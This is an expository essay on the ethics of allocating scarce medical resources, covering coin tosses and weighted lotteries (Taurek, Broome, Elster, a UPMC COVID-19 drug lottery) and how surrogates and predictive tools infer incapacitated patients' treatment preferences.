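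Henning shares the feeling that a lottery is obligatory, but distrusts it. "Chance" can also mean opportunity, as when people say that everyone should have the chance of a decent life, and a liking for equal opportunity may carry over to coin tosses. The feeling is also rather weak. If a lifeboat captain has no coin, straws or dice on board, hardly anyone would call him immoral for choosing without a lottery, or for setting out without a coin. If Henning is right, Harsanyi can more easily dismiss Diamond's objection about fair lotteries, and followers of John Taurek, who denied that a rescuer must save the larger of two groups, cannot insist on a coin toss between the groups either.

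### Practical reasons to draw lots

In *Taming Chance*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1987) starts his case for lotteries with situations where reasons cannot settle the choice. Candidates may have the same score, the difference between them may be too small to be worth finding out, or nobody may be able to compare their claims, as with a teenager's need and a middle-aged man's. Any arbitrary criterion could then settle the matter, and people have even proposed choosing the tallest or the ugliest. Elster prefers lots because they are simple and work everywhere. Height and beauty tend to go with higher earnings, so using them would give more to people who already have more, and criteria that people can influence encourage them to waste effort on qualifying.

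Lots also prevent corruption. Officials who must draw lots cannot reward friends or punish enemies, and claimants have less reason to bribe or threaten them. This can justify a lottery even when there is a best candidate. An army that cares only about fitness might still choose its conscripts by lot, so that men do not injure themselves to escape service. The coordinator's coin gives less protection, since she tosses it only after declaring a tie. If B's claim is really weaker, a bribe could still persuade her to call the two equal, though it would get B only an even chance of the kidney.

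This protection depends on an honest draw. In an old story that Elster retells, Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had already taken his horse there to meet a mare. Honest organisers can also run a faulty draw. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which used numbers from 1 to 9,000, none of the first 2,400 numbers drawn fell between 300 and 600, which is practically impossible if the numbers are well mixed. As a safeguard, Elster suggests that one person propose the event that will decide and another say which result favours whom, much as one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The coordinator could supply the coin and let a colleague say whether heads means A or B.

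Lots also save effort, but this is a weak reason to use them when lives are at stake. An employer may sensibly draw lots among qualified applicants instead of paying for more interviews. Elster doubts that the argument often works when goods are allocated by need, because a detectable difference in need is usually too large to ignore. Fumagalli adds that with life-saving treatment, the burden of finding out more is usually small compared with what depends on it.

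Henning also accepts that relieving the decider is a reason to hold a lottery. But the coordinator is still responsible for letting a coin settle who lives, and for overlooking any difference between the patients.

Lotteries have drawbacks. People have little reason to prepare for a position that is assigned by lot, and a fund that gave out research grants at random would soon receive many more bad applications. Elster thinks families may avoid leaving the whole farm to an heir chosen by lot because that heir would have had no time to learn to run it. A lottery to break a tie between two patients who are already ill has few such effects.

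### A rescuer and an official

Henning's doubts are most convincing in the case of a private rescuer. The lifeboat captain must not act on bad reasons, but he has no general duty to prove to everyone that he didn't. If he picks the nearer of two swimmers, or the one who caught his eye, it would be harsh to punish him for not tossing a coin.

Henning grants that public institutions may have to show that they are impartial, because they spend public money and sometimes have the power to coerce. But he thinks a lottery is not the best way to show it. Suppose a hospital wants to rule out sexism when a man and a woman have equal claims. Tossing a coin for each case could, by bad luck, select mostly men. The hospital could instead toss once between two sequences, woman-man-woman-man and man-woman-man-woman, and follow the winning one from then on. Everyone would have had an equal chance, and the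 numbers would come out even. Henning then questions whether even the single toss is needed. A sexist official would have no reason to prefer either sequence, so an official might as well pick one. If that is acceptable, the hospital could instead set a quota and let officials choose as they like, provided they save equal numbers of men and women.

The argument depends on Henning's stipulation, in a footnote, that people in this society differ in sex and hardly anything else, so there is no other bias to fear. Real patients differ in race, class, religion and whom they know. A quota for men and women does not stop an official from picking the richest woman every time it is a woman's turn, and it does not help if A and B are both women. A hospital could add more quotas, but not one for every kind of favouritism, including friendship and bribery. A coin toss keeps all of these from affecting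 the choice. When the sequence is known, everyone can also see whose turn is next, which invites the kind of manoeuvring that Elster wants lotteries to prevent.

Unlike the captain, the coordinator therefore has a reason to toss a coin. She makes such decisions repeatedly, for an employer and patients who cannot know what she is thinking, and she can easily keep a coin in her desk. She has a duty to use a procedure that others can check. A witnessed toss is the easiest such procedure, though it may not be the only one. This duty supports something close to the Lottery Requirement for officials, but it is based on accountability rather than on any claim A or B has to an equal chance.

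Suppose a trustee owes impartiality to three siblings who all want the same painting, and none has a better claim. She may be able to keep her reasons private, but if she simply picks the eldest, the others have only her word that she was not playing favourites. Drawing lots in front of all three would show them that she was not. Elster notes that Danish law uses a lottery when several heirs want the same object from an estate.

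### What to tell the loser

If the coordinator picks A, she can tell B only that she chose A for no particular reason. Henning concedes that this is less consoling than telling B that B had the same chance. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, thinks an equal chance is not enough, and that the loser should also be able to hear, truthfully, "you could easily have won".

A coin toss makes this true, because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have given B the kidney. Spiekermann contrasts it with an example based on Dutch universities, which used to allocate some places by lottery. Suppose two fifty-year-olds need the same good, and the allocator gives it to whoever drew the lower number in the university lottery decades ago. The original draw was fair, and nobody remembers the numbers. But if the loser had drawn a low number then, he would have gone to a different city,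 made other friends and become a rather different person. "You could easily have won" is hardly true of the man he is now. Deciding by whether someone was conceived on an even or an odd date is worse still, because with a different date that person would almost certainly never have existed.

Spiekermann therefore wants a lottery that each claimant, much as they are now, would have won if things had gone slightly differently. This must be equally true of both claimants. He argues that using such a lottery respects the losers as the people they are. It also spares them the discovery that their hopes were empty from the start. So B has a reason to prefer a coin toss to a name already written on a piece of paper, even if both offer the same odds of survival.

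The philosopher Johann Frick compares a ticket in a lottery that has yet to be drawn with a scratch card that is already certain to win or lose. He argues that if the odds are the same, nobody has good reason to refuse a small payment to swap the ticket for the scratch card. Spiekermann replies that people can reasonably care about how a result comes about, and that the scratch card's buyer could easily have taken a different card. Both may be right, because Frick's example is about what to choose beforehand, when only the odds and the prize seem to matter, while Spiekermann's concern is what someone can say to the loser afterwards. Spiekermann assumes from the start that the allocator wants to use a lottery, so his argument is better at choosing between kinds of lottery than at showing that a lottery is necessary. It gives the coordinator a reason to toss the coin that evening rather than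 rely on numbers that the hospital assigned years ago.

A coin toss can give B's family a good explanation even if it doesn't comfort them, because they would know that nobody had judged B's life to be worth less. Lotteries have sometimes been used to spare the loser's feelings. In seventeenth-century England, local gentry sometimes persuaded parliamentary candidates to draw lots so that neither lost face. But Elster doubts that sparing people's feelings is a good reason to introduce a lottery. He cites psychological research in which people who lost under a fair procedure were still dissatisfied, and a study of the American draft lottery in which men with unlucky numbers tended to think less of themselves. Other findings conflict with these.

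### Whether there are ties to break

Doctors and ethicists disagree about how much lotteries matter in practice. Fumagalli argues that hospitals should usually give life-saving treatment directly to the patient with the strongest claim, on grounds such as medical need and the likely speed of recovery. Exact ties are very rare, and the smallest change in either patient's condition would break one. Broome thinks a lottery would be of little use if it only broke exact ties, but he would also use one for patients who are "tied within the limits of comparability". Fumagalli replies that doctors can often find a difference that matters, and that even when they can't, just picking a patient might do as well as a lottery.

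Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, compare two ways to break a tie that a hospital's main criteria leave unresolved. The hospital can hold a lottery, or it can use a secondary consideration, which is one that is not among the criteria for setting priorities. They accept the argument that a lottery preserves impartiality but reject the argument for secondary considerations.

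A committee that always breaks ties in favour of the patient who lives further from a dialysis unit is using a secondary consideration. Saunders's argument about selection applies here. If distance affects how badly someone needs a transplant, the committee should have counted it before declaring a tie, and if it doesn't, a patient should not die for living near the unit. If the committee replies that distance matters a little, but too little to outweigh any of the main criteria, then a patient who lives a hundred miles away would win an exact tie but lose if the other patient had waited a single day longer. It is hard to see why distance should decide who lives in the first case and not matter at all in the second.

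Fumagalli's point about rarity also depends on how finely the hospital measures. A formula that gives A 61.3 points and B 61.2 breaks the tie on paper, but if the scores are accurate only to within a point, the coordinator can't tell from that difference who has the stronger claim. A may have scored higher only because A's doctor fills in forms more generously, and in that case a coin toss is the better tiebreaker.

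## Lotteries when numbers or claims differ

A coin toss suits A and B because each needs the whole kidney and neither has the better claim. The coordinator's decision is harder if one option would save more people, or if one claim is stronger but the weaker one still deserves some weight.

### One person against five

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines owning the only supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, the owner should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

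Taurek disagrees. He thinks the owner could give David the drug without doing wrong if David were a friend. But friendship is normally a weak excuse for neglecting a duty. It would not excuse an army doctor who gave a foreign friend the medicine that five of the army's own soldiers needed, or an owner who had signed a contract to deliver the drug to the five. Taurek concludes that if liking David is enough to excuse the owner here, the owner had no duty to the five in the first place.

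Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. David may surely take it himself, and if someone tells him that five deaths would be worse than one, he can ask "Worse for whom?" David and each of the five stand to lose one life, but nobody stands to lose five. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one because their value to him adds up, but he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose.

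If David may prefer his own life, Taurek argues, then anyone without special obligations may take David's side. He accepts the startling consequence that a stranger who could save either one person's life or another person's arm would do nothing wrong by saving the arm. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978), an early reply, traces this consequence to the premise that a bystander ought to do whatever the owner of the arm ought to do. That premise is easy to doubt, because morality may let the owner refuse a sacrifice as large as an arm, but the bystander would sacrifice nothing.

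When all six are strangers, Taurek says he would toss a coin to choose between the five and David. This gives everyone an even chance, which seems to him to best express equal concern. He would do the same with fifty people against one.

Many philosophers have read this as a duty to toss a coin. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, points out that Taurek never asserts such a duty. Taurek writes about what he would do or is inclined to do, and elsewhere he separates such remarks from claims about what is right. His arguments support only a permission to save either group, since an owner who may give the drug to a friend does not owe the others a chance at it. Doggett also repeats a story from Frances Kamm that Taurek came to the problem through conflicts among his own children. A father who settles a quarrel with eeny-meeny-miney-moe has not wronged anyone. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in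 *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, read Taurek the same way.

### What each procedure gives the six

The coin saves five people half the time and one person the other half, so on average it saves

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

A weighted lottery does better. Jens Timmermann proposed one in 2004, which Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, describes. The rescuer spins a wheel with an equal sector for each person, goes to the winner, and then also saves anyone else who is there. In Taurek's case five of the six sectors lead to the five, so the average is

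5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 4.33

Giving the drug to the five without a draw saves 5.

An agent might act for all six before anybody knows which of them will need the whole supply, when each is equally likely to be that person. With the coin, everyone's chance of survival is 0.5 in either position. With the wheel, each person has a 5/6 chance of being among the five, who survive with a chance of 5/6, and a 1/6 chance of being the one, who survives with a chance of 1/6. Each person's overall chance is therefore 26/36, or 0.72. If the agent always saves the five, it is 5/6, or 0.83.

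| Procedure | Average number saved | Each of the five, places known | The one, places known | Each person, places unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted lottery | 4.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Save the five | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

If they want the best chance of living, all six would instruct the agent to save the five. This doesn't require them to care about one another, or anyone to add one person's loss to another's. The last column is the average number saved divided by six, so whenever people are equally likely to end up in any place, the rule that saves the most people also gives each of them the best chance.

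Timmermann thinks people might accept a somewhat lower chance of survival so that their claim is never dismissed at the outset. Here, spinning the wheel would raise their chance of dying by 0.11, or about one in nine. Bradley replies that people want a chance later only because they want to survive, so they should take the higher chance now.

### Owners who agree in advance

Taurek recognized the strength of this argument and discussed a version of it. In his example, a volcano threatens an island, with a large crowd waiting at the north end and a handful of people at the south. The captain of the only Coast Guard ship is midway between them. If he tossed a coin and sailed south, his crew, the government and the press would be appalled.

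Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north to the larger group, but he bases it on who owns the ship. The islanders paid for it together, and each has an equal claim to its use. When they bought it, nobody knew where they would be when disaster struck, so they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger number, because that gave each of them the best chance of rescue. The captain owes the people he leaves behind a justification, and he can cite this policy, which they accepted at least in theory. Unlike the captain, a private citizen could sail south to rescue friends without causing much outcry.

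The agreement depends on the owners' ignorance. If ninety islanders live in the north and ten in the south, a policy of saving the larger number benefits only the northerners, though each southerner contributes as much. Taurek thinks the southerners could reasonably insist on an equal chance, a lower premium or some benefit elsewhere. He admits in a footnote that governments buy many things, and that the southerners may gain from the next purchase what they lose on this one, but he despairs of finding a clear argument there.

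The coordinator's hospital resembles the ship because people pay for it, through taxes or insurance, before they know what they will need. So if she had to divide Taurek's drug, she should save the five. But some patients may have been born with a condition that means they will always need five times the usual dose. Like the southerners, they were always going to lose under this rule, so the hospital would owe them something more, perhaps a separate reserve of the drug.

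None of this binds a private rescuer. The six strangers did not pay for Taurek's drug and gave him no instructions. They would have agreed on a rule if asked before they fell ill, but that does not make him their agent, so an argument that he must save the five needs another premise.

### Replies that do without an agreement

Barnett's *Save the Five* offers a principle that is hard to reject: if a rescuer can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anybody else, the rescuer should. In one example, someone rolled a die yesterday to decide which of six numbered people would go alone to a small island while the other five went to a big one. The rescuer does not know the result and has one ship.

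Barnett divides the choice into six smaller ones. For each person, the rescuer can press a button that saves them only if their number came up, or another that saves them only if it did not. The second button gives that person a 5/6 chance instead of 1/6 and changes nothing for anyone else. Pressing the second button for all six is the same as sending the ship to the big island, so sending it to the small island gives each person the worse chance.

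The rescuer could also use the first button for person 1 and the second for the rest. Everyone then lives if the die showed a 1, and two people die otherwise. Some philosophers might prefer this because it leaves some hope that nobody will die. Barnett thinks it wrongs person 1, whose chance of survival falls from 5/6 to 1/6 merely to correlate their fate with the others'. Mixing the buttons also saves only 4.33 people on average.

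Taurek could accept all this while the rescuer does not know who is where, and still toss a coin once the rescuer finds out. Barnett asks what the rescuer would have to learn to make the coin toss right. It can hardly matter that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order, or has a certain face or social security number. Detailed knowledge of everyone's life might matter, as the philosopher Caspar Hare has suggested in other contexts. But then Taurek's view would apply only to people whom the rescuer knows well and does not especially care about, and such cases are rare.

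This is a strong reply, but it depends entirely on what the rescuer knows. David knows who he is, so if the rescuer tells him that saving the five gives him the best chance, he can truthfully answer that it gives him none. Barnett assumes that what the victims know is irrelevant. Anyone who thinks, as Taurek does, that the rescuer must be able to justify the choice to each person separately has a reason to disagree.

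Bradley's own argument compares the same choice before and after Batman knows who will be alone. The Joker has captured Alice, Bob and Carol and will divide them at random into a pair and a single hostage. At noon Batman must fill in a form saying which group to save. He chooses the pair, because that gives each hostage a 2/3 chance of being saved, compared with 1/2 if he tosses a coin and 5/9 if he spins Timmermann's wheel. The Joker then puts Carol on her own, loses the form, and at one o'clock asks Batman to fill in another. Bradley thinks it would be absurd for Batman to toss a coin at this point, since he already knew at noon that somebody would be alone, and Carol has been unlucky but not mistreated.

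That is convincing if Batman is acting for the hostages. They would all have given him the same instruction at noon, and Carol cannot cancel it on her own just because it turned out badly for her. It is less convincing against someone who thinks only that a private rescuer may save either group. If Carol were Batman's sister, many people would let him change the form, so finding out who is where can sometimes affect what a rescuer may do. Bradley has to show that finding this out never matters among strangers.

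Iwao Hirose's *Saving the Greater Number Without Combining Claims* (2001) gives a shorter argument. Saving David alone is as good as saving any one of the five alone, because no person matters more than another. Saving all five is better than saving that one alone, because it is better for the other four and worse for nobody. Therefore saving the five is better than saving David. Taurek would reject the first step, because he thinks an outcome can be good, or as good as another, only for somebody.

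In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen tries to break this stalemate by arguing that people who ignore numbers will make cyclical choices. The argument develops an example by Michael Otsuka, in which four people have lost the use of all their limbs and a doctor has three pills. Three of the patients would each regain the use of both arms from one pill and gain nothing from additional pills. The fourth, Susan, would regain the use of one arm from one pill, both arms from two, and both arms and a leg from three.

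| Pills to Susan | The other three | Susan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three people regain both arms | Regains nothing |
| 1 | Two people regain both arms | Regains one arm |
| 2 | One person regains both arms | Regains both arms |
| 3 | Nobody regains anything | Regains both arms and a leg |

With each step down the table, somebody loses two arms and Susan gains one limb, so each row seems worse than the one above. But when comparing the last row with the first, a doctor who ignores numbers can only weigh Susan's three limbs against one other patient's two arms, and so favours Susan. The last row is then both better and worse than the first.

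Kirsten Meyer objected that when two people are equally badly off and both could gain something serious, neither has the stronger claim, even if one would gain more. Cohen therefore revises the example, making the differences in pain so large that ignoring them would be perverse. Cohen's conclusion is also narrower than Otsuka's. A weighted lottery avoids the circle because it gives numbers some influence, so the argument applies only to those who, like Taurek, give numbers no influence.

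Cohen claims to use no premise that Taurek explicitly rejects. But the argument assumes that a rescuer must prevent the much greater of two serious harms, and Taurek would let a stranger save one person's arm and leave someone else to die. Taurek can escape the circle by rejecting that assumption, though few people will want to follow him. Cohen also mentions Tim Willenken's argument that common-sense morality produces circles of its own. If it does, circles are a poor reason to single out Taurek.

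### When the groups are nearly equal

Tossing a coin is easiest to defend when the groups are large and almost the same size. Lang and Lawlor imagine two meteorites heading for two islands, one with 100,000,002 inhabitants and the other with 100,000,001. A third country can destroy only one of them. Its president is about to toss a coin when a researcher arrives with the exact figures. It seems absurd that one extra person should decide which island is saved.

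A coin toss saves fewer people on average than choosing the larger group, and the shortfall is half the difference in size between the groups. With the two islands, the shortfall is half a life, and the toss gives 100,000,001 people an even chance of being saved when they would otherwise have none. When only one person gains that chance, the shortfall is two lives if the larger group has five people and 24.5 if it has fifty. Lang and Lawlor conclude that the number of people saved and the chance each person gets both have value, and that either can outweigh the other. Lawlor had already argued in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers matter but are not always decisive.

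They also think Taurek was wrong to dismiss numbers on the ground that no one person suffers five deaths. No one person experiences the fairness of a coin toss either, because fairness is a relation between what different people get. A rescuer who can step back from each person's perspective to compare their chances can also step back to count how many would live. Similarly, someone who has made one promise to each of six people, and can keep either five of the promises or one, has a reason to keep the five, even though no single person receives all five.

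Bradley objects that this approach would have Batman change his mind too. Before the Joker divides 2,000,001 hostages into two nearly equal groups, everyone would prefer Batman to save the larger one, yet afterwards he would toss a coin. But this preference is extremely weak. In the two-island case, someone who did not know which island they would live on would improve their chance of survival by about two and a half in a billion if the president always saved the larger. A slight wish for fair treatment could outweigh that. No census is accurate to one person in a hundred million, so a real president would also have little reason to trust the researcher's figures.

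Lang and Lawlor give no formula for the cases in between, and do not think they need one. That may be acceptable for an individual rescuer, but a hospital whose staff must treat like cases alike would have to set a threshold, preferably before the patients arrive.

A weighted lottery is one way to avoid a sharp line. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, answers objections from Scanlon and Hirose and argues for such lotteries from fairness and Pareto-optimality, the idea that nobody should miss a benefit they could have without making others worse off. *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (2024) uses "absolute fairness" for the aim of saving more claimants rather than fewer, which the weights are meant to serve. When the choice is between one person and a group, weighting by size loses, on average, less than one life more than always saving the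 group, however large the group is. With fifty against one, the average loss is 0.96 lives. But the lottery can still lead a rescuer to let fifty people die, and the small average loss is unlikely to console their families.

### When one claim is stronger

The coordinator will more often face two patients with unequal claims than two groups of unequal size. Suppose A has waited longer than B, so A's claim has a strength of 3 and B's a strength of 2. Broome's rule of proportion would give A a 60 per cent chance of the kidney and B a 40 per cent chance, which the coordinator could arrange by putting three tickets in a hat for A and two for B.

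The appeal of weighted lotteries is clearest over many decisions. If the hospital faces a hundred similar pairs and always gives the kidney to the person with the stronger claim, the hundred people with weaker claims get nothing, even though each had a claim two-thirds as strong as the other person's. Weighted lotteries would give them about forty of the kidneys.

Brad Hooker raised an objection to weighted lotteries that Wintein and Heilmann (2018) regard as serious in *Dividing the indivisible*. Ann needs a dose of medicine to save her life, and Bonny needs the same dose to save her little finger. Even if a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a weighted lottery gives Bonny about one chance in a thousand, and if Bonny wins, Ann dies so that Bonny can keep her finger. Hooker thinks it is completely fair just to give Ann the medicine.

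Broome can reply that fairness is only one consideration, and that saving Ann's life outweighs it. This gets the right result, but it implies that Bonny suffers a small unfairness, and it is hard to see what she could complain about. Piller argues that critics have misunderstood the structure of Broome's theory and so its implications, yet Wintein and Heilmann list him among those who agree with Hooker about this kind of case.

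Hugh Lazenby keeps Broome's idea of proportion but puts results before chances, so lotteries serve mainly to break ties. Wintein and Heilmann report his fairness ranking for a good worth 100 that Dillon and Emma both claim, with strengths of 6 and 4. The fairest allocation gives Dillon 60 and Emma 40. If the good can't be divided, the fairest option is to destroy it, followed by giving it all to Dillon, a weighted lottery, a coin toss, and giving it all to Emma.

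This works well for Ann and Bonny but less well when the claims are nearly equal, because the person with a tiny advantage gets everything. Wintein and Heilmann answer that people accept this in elections, sport and competitive bidding. But in those cases everyone has agreed beforehand on a precise measure, such as votes or seconds. A hospital's scores are rougher, so a sensible rule would give A the kidney only when A's claim is clearly stronger, and hold a lottery when the scores are close.

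### Sharing out several things at once

Broome's theory does not specify exactly how to allocate several indivisible goods. Wintein and Heilmann take a method from apportionment theory, which mathematicians developed to share out seats in a parliament. In their example, Jones has promised nine computers to Smith, eight to Brown and three to Clark, but has only four. Exactly proportional shares would be 1.8 computers for Smith, 1.6 for Brown and 0.6 for Clark.

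One approach, which they take from the philosopher Benjamin Curtis, gives Smith and Brown one computer each and holds a weighted lottery for the other two. Smith has a 0.8 chance of getting one of them, and Brown and Clark have a 0.6 chance each. Webster's method, which Wintein and Heilmann prefer, needs no draw here:

1. Divide every claim by the same number and round each result to the nearest whole number. Dividing by 5 gives 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6, which round to 2, 2 and 1. That is five computers, one too many.
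2. Try a larger number. Dividing by 5.5 gives about 1.64, 1.45 and 0.55, which round to 2, 1 and 1. That makes four, so Smith gets two computers and Brown and Clark get one each.

If more than one allocation fits, an equal lottery decides between them. With a single kidney, the method gives it to whoever has the strongest claim, so it avoids Hooker's objection.

A seemingly simpler method gives everyone the whole part of their share and hands out what is left to those with the largest fractions. But it can give someone less when there is more to share. A landlord leaves six horses to Alice, six to Bob and one to Charlie, and thieves take all but five. The simpler method gives Alice and Bob two horses each and Charlie one. If one of the stolen horses then comes back, the same method gives Alice and Bob three each and Charlie none. Webster's method never has this problem, and Wintein and Heilmann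 cite a proof that it also avoids two related paradoxes.

Charlie may still prefer the lottery. With five horses, Webster's method gives him none and uses a draw only to decide whether Alice or Bob gets the odd one. If the same shortage recurred every year and the executor treated each year separately, Charlie would never get a horse. A weighted lottery would give him a horse in about five years out of thirteen, which matches his share. An institution that repeats the same kind of allocation can solve this without a lottery by keeping a running total of each claimant's shortfall, but only if the same claimants come back. Patients who need a kidney today may die before the hospital can make up their shortfall.

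### A weighted lottery for a COVID-19 drug

From December 2021 to February 2022, UPMC, a large American health system, used a weighted lottery to allocate a scarce drug, tixagevimab with cilgavimab (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023, *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*). This antibody combination helped protect people with weak immune systems before they caught the virus that causes COVID-19.

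About 200,000 UPMC patients were eligible for the drug. According to the news report *Study*, in Business Journal Daily, the team first narrowed the list to the 10,834 with the weakest immune systems. Of these, D’Imperio reports, 16.6 per cent lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 7.1 per cent were Black. The draw gave patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice the odds of the others. The team believed that poorer patients and those from racial minorities were more likely to become seriously ill if they caught COVID-19, but it weighted the draw only by neighbourhood because other factors were impractical.

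If each patient from a disadvantaged neighbourhood has two tickets and everyone else has one, the first group holds

(2 × 16.6) / (2 × 16.6 + 83.4) = 28.5 per cent

of the tickets. While doses are very scarce, it should therefore get about 28 per cent of them, compared with 16.6 per cent in an equal draw.

The design combines Hooker's approach with Broome's. UPMC gave outright priority to the patients with the greatest medical need, where it could measure a large difference between individuals. It used weights only for a difference that it could estimate roughly, by neighbourhood. Strict priority for disadvantaged neighbourhoods would have put about 1,800 people ahead of everyone else, including some who were less likely to fall seriously ill than patients living elsewhere. An equal draw would have ignored the difference between neighbourhoods.

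McCreary and colleagues tested whether the lottery promoted allocation to disadvantaged patients, and D'Imperio reports that it did. That result was likely because the lottery doubled those patients' odds. McCreary has stressed that a fair allocation does not guarantee that patients will receive the drug. Winners still have to answer the hospital's call, trust the drug and get to the clinic. McCreary says UPMC also achieved equity in receipt among its most disadvantaged patients, which took much more work than the draw.

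## Working out what the principal would choose

Suppose A wins the coin toss but is in a coma, so her daughter must accept or refuse the kidney for her. The daughter is A's surrogate, the usual word for someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. For years A told friends that her religion, which her daughter does not share, forbade her to take an organ from the dead. With the transplant, A would probably live ten years longer.

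The daughter would refuse under substituted judgement, because A would have refused, but she would probably accept under the best-interests standard. A's well-being includes more than her health, so the daughter would have to count the distress A might feel on waking with a dead stranger's kidney, but ten years of life could easily outweigh that distress.

### Two standards for a surrogate

The main argument for substituted judgement is respect for autonomy. If A were awake, she could refuse the kidney even if her daughter thought her foolish, and her coma does not give anyone else the right to overrule her religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe the standard as a way of respecting a patient's former autonomy, because it bases the decision on what she valued when she could last decide for herself.

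The main argument for the best-interests standard is that a surrogate owes the patient loyalty. Pringle (2024), in *In Defence of the Best Interest Standard*, argues that a surrogate is the patient's fiduciary and must therefore choose whatever she believes will bring the patient the greatest net benefit. Other people's interests count only so far as they affect the patient's own. A's daughter could consider her own exhaustion if it would make her a worse carer, but she could not refuse the kidney so that B might have it. Pringle is writing about sick children, and applies the standard only where the patient left no valid instructions and substituted judgement is impossible. It is impossible for a small child, who has no settled views about surgery to reconstruct, but A has told everyone hers.

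Such a surrogate is the wrong person to choose between A and B, as is a surgeon whom A has appointed to decide on her behalf. If the coordinator makes that choice by inferring preferences, she has to infer what the hospital would want.

According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, American doctors in a national survey largely agreed that surrogates should put what the patient would have wanted ahead of the patient's best interests. But in another study of mainly white, educated American women, 78 per cent of surrogates had focused more on the patient's well-being.

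### Preferences as evidence and preferences with authority

Both standards make A's preferences important, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out, but for different reasons. Under the best-interests standard, a preference is evidence of what is good for A. If she always chose evening dialysis, evenings probably suited her. But other evidence can outweigh this, so if the nurses' notes show that she slept badly after every evening session, her daughter should switch her to mornings. Under substituted judgement, a preference has authority of its own, so it settles the matter even if the daughter is certain that following it would be bad for A.

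*Annotated Dissertation Chapter Outline*, a summary of a philosophical thesis on acting for others, makes the same distinction between a benefactor and a trustee. A benefactor acts for someone's good, while a trustee acts on someone's behalf and must allow for values that conflict with that person's well-being. Some theories of well-being make this distinction less clear by defining a person's good as whatever they would want if they were fully informed. The outline responds that such theories describe what is good according to the person rather than what is good for them.

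According to the outline, the daughter also cannot escape the conflict by accepting the kidney and trusting that A will thank her later, because the treatment may itself produce the gratitude. A manipulative enough upbringing could guarantee that a child later approves of it, but that approval would not make it right.

The refusal the daughter infers deserves the same respect as one from A herself only if her inference is sound, and most patients leave weaker evidence of what they would choose than A did.

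### How well relatives and doctors guess

Researchers use imagined situations to test how well surrogates predict patients' choices, because a patient in a coma cannot say whether a guess was right. They ask patients who can still make decisions what they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has spent a few months in a coma after a stroke, breathes only with a machine and is unlikely to wake, and both are asked about whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stops.

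David Shalowitz and two co-authors reviewed 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler add in a follow-up article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), that several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates.

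Later research finds a similar average level of agreement, but results vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71 per cent for scenarios involving impaired thinking, with a range from 33 to 100. The evidence on prior discussion is also more mixed than the 2006 review suggests. In one of the studies of dementia and similar conditions, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes earlier work in which discussion seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know.

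Percentages like these can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. A study of imagined strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

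The study therefore also used kappa, a statistic that measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Both patients and surrogates said "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time, so even unrelated answers would have agreed in about 95.1 per cent of cases:

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

That was the best result of the four scenarios, and the worst was −0.02. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. This is too strong for the 68 per cent in the 2006 review, but it fits the stroke study quite well.

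Surrogates may err because they cannot fully set aside their own wishes, or because they and the person they represent feel differently about risk, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found among couples. Hospitals also lose track of wishes that patients have stated. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which care orders in the medical record matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time.

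### Predicting from what similar people want

If surrogates mostly reproduce common answers, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and his co-authors tested a simple one. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. They applied the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information. The rule takes no account of who the patient is, but it was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, while surrogates who knew the patient were right in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

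The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. It would use a large survey of what people say they would want, together with their age, sex, religion and so on. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, and the program would estimate how likely such a patient is to want the treatment. For example, it might estimate that 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

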